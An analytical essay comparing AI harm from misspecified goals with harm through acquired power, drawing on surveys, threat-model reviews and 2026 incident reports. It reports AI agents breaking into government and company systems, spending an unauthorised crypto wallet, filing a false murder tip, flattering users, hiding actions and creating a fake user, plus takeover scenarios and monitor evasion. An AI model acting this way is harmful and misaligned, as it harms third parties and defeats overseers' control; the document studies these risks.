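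| Medicare data portal, June 2026 | Research on medical spending | No | OpenAI discovered the breach weeks later |
| Cryptocurrency wallet, June 2026 | Finishing a task in a test | No | OpenAI discovered the payment in September |
| Break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, July 2026 | A high score on a hacking test | No | Others contained it before OpenAI noticed |

Records of what a system did usually show whether it went beyond its access, but it is much harder to tell why it did so.

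### A version of ChatGPT that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

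This was direct harm. People came to the model for conversation and advice, so it did not need to gain access to any other system or deceive its developers.

OpenAI trains such a model with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

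As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while users score them 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward for each answer is a weighted average of the main signal's score and the users' score.

| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

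Once users' ratings count for more than about 43% of the total, training favors flattery. Both signals contain useful information and neither has changed, so a developer who checked them separately might find nothing wrong. OpenAI likewise says each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good too. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and launched the update. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into the reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it. Christiano's imaginary police department has the same weakness, because it judges its success by the crime reports that its AI system has learned to suppress.

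By Sunday, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had noticed the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. This fits Carlsmith's argument that people can usually correct harm from a system that doesn't seek power. But this was a fairly easy case because the flattery was blatant. A model that was only slightly too agreeable might have passed the same tests and stayed in use. Restoring the old version also didn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

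The model clearly used only the access it had. It is less clear which part of the training was to blame, since OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

Social media feeds that rank posts by how likely people are to react to them are an older example of a system optimizing for approval or attention, and critics have long blamed them for political division. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in how polarized they were.

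### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

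Anyone can use that form, so the model didn't acquire any access. Sending a tip is also an obvious example of what people do on such a page. The instruction apparently didn't rule out tasks that could affect real people, so this looks like direct harm from a misspecified objective.

It might instead have been a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, since Haiku may have treated the form as part of an exercise. But Haiku claimed to have seen something it couldn't have seen, and a person given the same instruction would probably have known not to do that.

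The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so the harm was close to zero. But nobody at the police department knew about the tip until Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later, on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). If a detective had received the tip and followed it up, correcting the model afterward wouldn't have recovered the lost time.

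### Access taken on the way to a task

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. OpenAI had assigned it the research and was running it internally without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages the Australian government released in November, reports that on June 19 the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

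OpenAI told the agency responsible that it had found no evidence that the AI agent reached patients' records, personal information or passwords, deleted data, or set up a way to get back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct implications were minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

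This incident belongs in the acquired-power category, because the non-public data would have stayed private if the agent had used only the access people gave it. But the agent gained very little power, and knowing more about medical spending harms nobody.

The incident is a poor test of whether people could have stopped the agent, because nobody tried. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. It emailed the Australian agency at its inbox for public tips on September 10, and agency staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours later.

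OpenAI now publishes reports on such cases. By mid-October it had described 19, mostly from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. The site blocked its first request, but the agent eventually got past the controls, even though its reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical.

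In another case, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it to complete its task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A third model was looking up public data when it got into an organization's internal systems.

These agents seem to have noticed a question about permission, because they raised the objection and then found a reason to dismiss it. That makes ignorance a less likely explanation than it was for the police tip.

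Anthropic's models behaved in similar ways. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four categories. In one, which probably includes the police tip, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it shouldn't have. In the others, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its own web-reading tool. Anthropic called most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

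Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and that it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. OpenAI did the same for models in training or evaluation. Both companies therefore limited what their models could reach while still working out how to change what the models would try. This helps against harm from either a misspecified goal or acquired power, because a model can't submit a false tip or break into a portal if it can't reach the website.

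### Persistence or instrumental convergence

These break-ins may be early examples of instrumental convergence, since access and money help with many different goals. Another explanation is that training has taught the agents never to give up, so they treat security barriers like any other problem to solve.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz favors the first reading. On the blog thezvi, he describes models that get around their restrictions to finish a task as using "early forms of instrumental convergence". The tasks varied. One agent was studying health spending, and another needed to make a payment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to score well on a hacking test, and the company held the answers. OpenAI, quoted in Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026), said the agent had become "hyperfocused" on its score. All of these agents took access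 or money that nobody had offered them.

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, and one of them looks even more like the classic theory. During a security exercise, the model Claude Mythos 5 needed to pay for something in order to continue, so it looked for money. When it couldn't get the money, it found a free alternative and carried on. It seems to have looked for money only to complete that one step.

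Other details in the assessment also support persistence as the explanation. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercises they were given, or that they tried to evade oversight. Some tried to stop, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Trying to stop is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from an agent that wanted to stay in operation.

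Training is also a plausible cause of persistence. If a grader scores only results, an agent that gets past a restriction can earn more reward than one that stops and reports that the task is impossible. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's agents probably did earn rewards for successful cheating, because the scoring program "pays out anyway" when it doesn't detect the cheating. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and didn't consistently flag the behavior as a problem. If this explanation is right, a misspecified reward led the agents to take access, so the misspecified goal and the acquired power were two stages of the same failure.

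This explanation is likely but not proven. Anthropic searched the training for the origin of one part of the problem, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It couldn't find a single cause, and the tendency didn't become more common during training.

The two readings are compatible. Persistence explains why an agent kept going after a website blocked it, and the usefulness of access explains why it then tried to break in. Of the three claims that Thorstad separates, the incidents support the claim that power helps with many goals. They give some support to the claim that agents will pursue power, at least for as long as a task lasts, and very little to the claim that agents will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity.

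Better evidence for the stronger claims would be an agent that took access it didn't yet need, kept it after finishing its task, or protected it from people who wanted it back. OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack found something close to the first of these. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), agents hacked parts of OpenAI's internal systems to cheat on tests or to gain more freedom of movement, which would help with almost any task. In at least one case, they shared notes on how to get in. In another disclosed case, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", a phrase from the headline of Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). On its face, this has more to do with who controls the agent than downloading hospital statistics does.

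Persistence could still be dangerous in an agent that has never valued power. An agent that treats every restriction as an obstacle might treat a shutdown order as one too. Carlsmith's argument that people can correct a faulty system assumes that the system won't resist.

### Whether the agents' explanations can be trusted

Choosing between these readings depends partly on what the agents wrote while they worked, and Anthropic has already changed its view of this evidence. In July, it described the first three of its four incidents as closer to operational failures, because it thought the models had attacked real companies in the belief that they were in a simulation. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and they regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on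 Claude's stated beliefs.

In an experiment, Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the original model had received from the systems, but not the rest of the exercise. These copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. The original model had apparently been biased toward concluding that they were not real, because that conclusion let it continue.

Anthropic also restarted the models partway through the first three incidents and edited what the models could see. This is closer to a controlled experiment than a record of events is, because it changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

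- Mythos 5 went on attacking when the evidence that its surroundings were real became clearer. It stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had known that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it.
- An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original incident, once it realized that the systems were real. In most of the reruns it kept attacking, so its good behavior may have been luck.

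These results suggest that the models tried to some extent to avoid harm, but not reliably. Clear evidence of harm or a lack of permission could make them give up the attack, so they don't seem to have been pursuing access for its own sake. Anthropic calls the problem recklessness, which seems about right. The company later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

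### What the published cases leave out

All the incidents were small compared with a catastrophe. The agents took data, money or access to computer systems, and none of them gained lasting control over anything important. We also can't tell from these incidents how an agent would behave if it had a realistic chance of keeping such control, because none of these agents had one.

The companies also decide much of what the public learns. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request, and left out some details of each case. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published a story. The companies may have good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting websites that still have security flaws, but outsiders can't assume that the published cases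 are a fair sample.

Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute found very different rates of this behavior, and neither rate is a good guide to how common it is in ordinary use. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found its four known incidents, which took place over seven runs, and no others as severe. That is about one run in 69 million, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to attack anything real. The institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the internet deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

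Known incidents don't include harm that nobody noticed. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days, and OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Anthropic tested its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on its own incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the systems weren't real. An agent that deliberately hid its actions might be even harder to catch.

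Direct harm may be even easier to miss. A break-in leaves traces, such as the web addresses Anthropic's search looked for, and its victim has a reason to complain. If a chatbot is slightly too agreeable, there is no break-in to find, and the people it misleads may give it a thumbs-up. So failures involving access that a system shouldn't have had aren't necessarily more common than direct ones, even though they make up most of the incidents companies have published recently.

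## Which failure researchers think more likely

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by either route, so estimates of which is more likely rest heavily on judgment. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett set out to collect such judgments from people who work on AI safety and governance. They wrote to 135 people, most of them at leading research organizations, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

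### Five scenarios and a large remainder

Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each of five scenarios was the one that had happened. They could also assign some probability to "other scenarios". Someone who thought a catastrophe almost impossible could therefore give the same answers as someone who thought it almost certain.

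| Scenario | What happens | Closest route |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Acquired power |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces several AIs that seek influence, and people lose all control or die out | Acquired power |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | Direct harm |
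| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans | Neither |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | Neither |

The influence-seeking and easy-to-measure scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Clarke and colleagues didn't sort the scenarios by route, so the routes in the last column are only rough matches.

The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The mean answers were 16% for "Superintelligence", 16% for influence-seeking and 18% for easy-to-measure goals. The first two scenarios involve acquired power and total 32%, compared with 18% for direct harm, but the wording of the options makes this comparison unreliable.

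Respondents also disagreed widely, despite the similar medians. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Few were sure of their answers, and the median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6.

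About 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these people may still find a sudden takeover just as plausible but expect something else to happen first. The probabilities also had to add up to 100%, and most of the rival scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years. A researcher who joined in 2014 might have given most of the total to the one scenario that anyone had described in detail, then had to lower that share as others appeared. The drop also doesn't show a move toward direct harm, since respondents could have shifted the probability to influence-seeking or war.

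### Where the scenarios overlap

Clarke and colleagues say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They admit, among other flaws, that the scenarios aren't properly separate, which is the flaw that matters most for comparing the two routes.

Respondents were supposed to count the easy-to-measure scenario only if neither of the two acquired-power scenarios also occurred. Suppose a respondent thinks that 40% of AI catastrophes would begin with systems pursuing easily measured goals, and that in three-quarters of those cases the systems would seize control to avoid being replaced. Under the instructions, that respondent should assign only 10% to the easy-to-measure scenario and put the other 30% elsewhere, even though those catastrophes also began with a faulty goal. A respondent with the same beliefs who overlooked the exclusion would write 40%.

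The "other" answers don't show which failure researchers think more likely either. Some respondents explained what they had in mind, and at least a few described variations on the first three scenarios in the table.

The definition of an AI catastrophe also caused confusion, because it covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One commenter pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. A respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include them, but agreed they should have said so.

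The survey is good evidence that specialists disagreed in 2020, but poor evidence about whether direct harm or harm through acquired power is more likely, because nobody asked respondents to choose between them.

### How DeepMind's safety team sorted the arguments

The 2022 review by Google DeepMind's safety team, which prompted the exchange between Wentworth and Shah, comes closer to addressing that question. In it, the team sorted ten *threat models*, which are published accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. The companion *Threat Model Literature Review* (2022) summarizes all ten.

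| Technical cause | Path: an AI that seeks power | Path: interacting systems that people can't easily stop |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Cohen and colleagues | Christiano's slow story; Critch |
| Both causes | Carlsmith; Christiano's sudden story; Cotra; Ngo; Shah | None |
| Goal misgeneralization | Soares; Hubinger | None |

The team put question marks in the two empty cells because it thought they might be gaps in the literature. A case that would fit is easy to imagine. A country's farms might depend on a thousand fertilizer plants, each with a controller that learned to fill trucks even though its owners had correctly rewarded sound fertilizer.

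Andrew Critch's threat model illustrates the right-hand column. Companies automate their management and then their engineering, and those that refuse lose out to competitors. The automated companies trade mostly with one another and produce as much as they can. People enjoy very cheap goods, but even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just placating them. Eventually production uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. It makes little difference which company automates first, because competition pushes the rest to do the same.

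The team also discussed which threat model would be the most likely explanation if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, and settled on one with both causes and a power-seeking AI. The closest published version is by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines a company training one model on a wide range of tasks with human ratings:

1. The model becomes a capable planner and learns that it is an AI in training, rated by people with predictable blind spots.
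2. It finds that it can sometimes get better ratings by looking honest and useful than by being so.
3. It behaves well while people can still correct it, and the company puts many copies to work on research.
4. As people lose track of what the copies are doing, the model takes control, either to secure its ratings for good or to pursue some other goal it picked up in training.

Because the trouble starts with faulty ratings, a vote for this story isn't a vote against misspecified objectives.

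Eight of the ten threat models involve power-seeking, but that doesn't mean harm through power-seeking is 80% likely. The team looked only at popular writings in which the main problem was technical, and said it hadn't analyzed interacting systems very much. It also defined specification gaming so broadly that a single badly rated example in a huge training set would qualify, even if it made no difference to the model. It's therefore unsurprising that half the threat models involve both causes.

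One entry is in the right-hand column partly because of which version of the story the reviewers chose to analyze. They thought Christiano had imagined power-seeking in his slow story, but they analyzed a version without it because that version differed most from the other stories and because many readers understood the story that way. They found this version more plausible in one respect, since people already optimize for bad measures in science and social media. But they found it less plausible that people would be unable to fix the problem if no AI was working against them.

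### Better evidence for the failure that worries people less

Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) shows a similar contrast. Hadshar reviewed the literature, built a database of examples and interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of whom were skeptical of that risk.

Hadshar found strong evidence of specification gaming, including harm from systems in real use. One health-care program predicted the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the program rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The program caused this harm directly, without any power beyond its job of scoring patients.

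The evidence for goal misgeneralization was weaker, with a few demonstrations and no known harm outside the laboratory. For power-seeking, Hadshar found strong arguments and formal proofs but no convincing example in a real-world system. Several of the researchers said that experiments and incidents were only a small part of why they were concerned.

In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within 15 years at about 10%, and power-seeking was her central threat model. Yet she called the evidence for power-seeking quite uncertain and the evidence for specification gaming strong. These views are consistent, because a common failure can be less likely to end in extinction than a rare one. Hadshar argues that a misspecified goal could cause harm on that scale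 only if it looked good enough for people to use the system where the stakes were very high, and then diverged extremely from what they wanted.

Hadshar's conclusion about specification gaming still holds, but the one about power-seeking needs revising. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are small-scale examples of the power-seeking that Hadshar couldn't find in 2023, though the case for expecting more extreme behavior still rests mainly on argument.

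*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) gives a more specific account of why training might produce break-ins. It analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. As an invented example, suppose the agent earns 10 points for success and loses 20 for getting caught. It succeeds 20% of the time if it obeys the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them. Obeying earns 2 points on average. Breaking the rules earns an average of 9 points minus 20 times the chance of getting caught, so it earns more than obeying whenever that chance is below 35%.

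Training that rewards an agent for its score can teach it to treat safety rules as obstacles. More training can make this worse if the agent gets better at avoiding the monitor. Baum adds that separate lessons in good behavior may not be enough, because an agent that can tell them from ordinary tasks might learn to obey only during the lessons. The analysis gives less reason to expect the agent to want power after the task is over.

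### Christiano's 2026 forecast

Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI on human ratings, opened his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

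Christiano's argument combines the two failures. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, said current training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. Models are learning to game the scoring, and Christiano fears that much more capable ones would do so by taking control.

He illustrated this with a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had given a challenge. The agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. It also hacked into a maintainer's email. The agent's only goal was to complete the challenge, but it treated the people in its way as something to manipulate.

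Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions that matter, and people can't stop them. Taken literally, this definition could also cover a world where people had gradually handed over that power, as in his slow story from 2019. But in Toronto he described methods that a system would use to win or keep control against opposition. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano warned that an AI could recruit human allies, exploit conflicts between people, and confuse the public about whether the AI or the government was to blame.

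The three-year figure also depends on how fast Christiano expects AI to improve. He told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Someone who agreed with him about scoring and power but expected slower progress would give a much lower figure. So the forecast is better evidence of how urgent he thinks the problem is than of how the risk divides between the two routes.

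### Cheating that becomes rarer and worse

Cheating on a task is still far from taking over, but on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how one might lead to the other. When a company catches a model cheating, it trains the model not to do that again, but the cheating it misses still earns reward. The model may learn not to cheat, or to cheat only when people can't find out. If companies then let such models run most of their AI research, the models might train successors that are even better at making problems look solved.

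Patel, the host, objected that parents also punish only the misbehavior they notice, yet most children don't grow up waiting for a chance to rob their parents. He added that newer models had done better on safety tests even as companies used far more reinforcement learning. He asked what could prove the theory wrong if good results only meant that models were hiding something.

Greenblatt replied that children have social instincts from evolution, and that AI models get vastly more training on how to get results. He accepted that better test scores were some evidence of better behavior, though models often recognize a test. He had expected bad behavior to become rarer but more severe, and thought this had roughly happened, apart from a recent rise in frequency that surprised him.

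Patel's question is fair, and Greenblatt only partly answers it. His prediction of "less often but worse" could be proved wrong, but it is about cheating, and a model could cheat badly for years without wanting control of anything. Greenblatt also said he wouldn't be shocked if companies solved these problems and the AI systems that took over their research turned out to be well aligned.

### Whose judgments these are

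The economist Daron Acemoglu also blames scoring for the recent break-ins but draws a different lesson. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), he argues that relentless training on imperfect measures, such as user approval and task completion, produces cheating, overconfidence and flattery. He warns that preventing rogue superintelligence is not the same as aligning AI with society, because the leaders of AI companies have very different interests from American workers or people in the developing world. He recommends using measures that are harder to game and confining models to clearly defined areas such as legal work.

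Those remedies could reduce both kinds of harm, since a model that handles only legal documents has fewer goals to get wrong and less access to exploit. Acemoglu's disagreement with Christiano seems to be largely about which problem deserves attention. Thorstad's disagreement is more basic, because he doubts that the usual arguments show AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

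The surveys of safety researchers mostly missed critics like these, because people who expect little danger from AI rarely make a career of preventing it. Respondents' jobs also seem to have affected which dangers they chose. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* notes that in the 2020 survey, people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while technical researchers worried more about AI systems optimizing for the wrong thing.

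The judgments aren't independent either. Christiano wrote two of the five scenarios in the survey and two of the ten threat models in DeepMind's review, and Shah both contributed a threat model and took part in the team's consensus. Agreement among people who have spent years reading and answering each other is some evidence, because they have examined the arguments closely, but it is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

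A large survey by AI Impacts avoids some of this by asking machine learning researchers in general. The median respondent appeared to put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, but that figure isn't specific to any scenario. To compare the two routes, a survey could ask respondents which catastrophe they think most likely and whether it would still happen if the AI used only the power people gave it.
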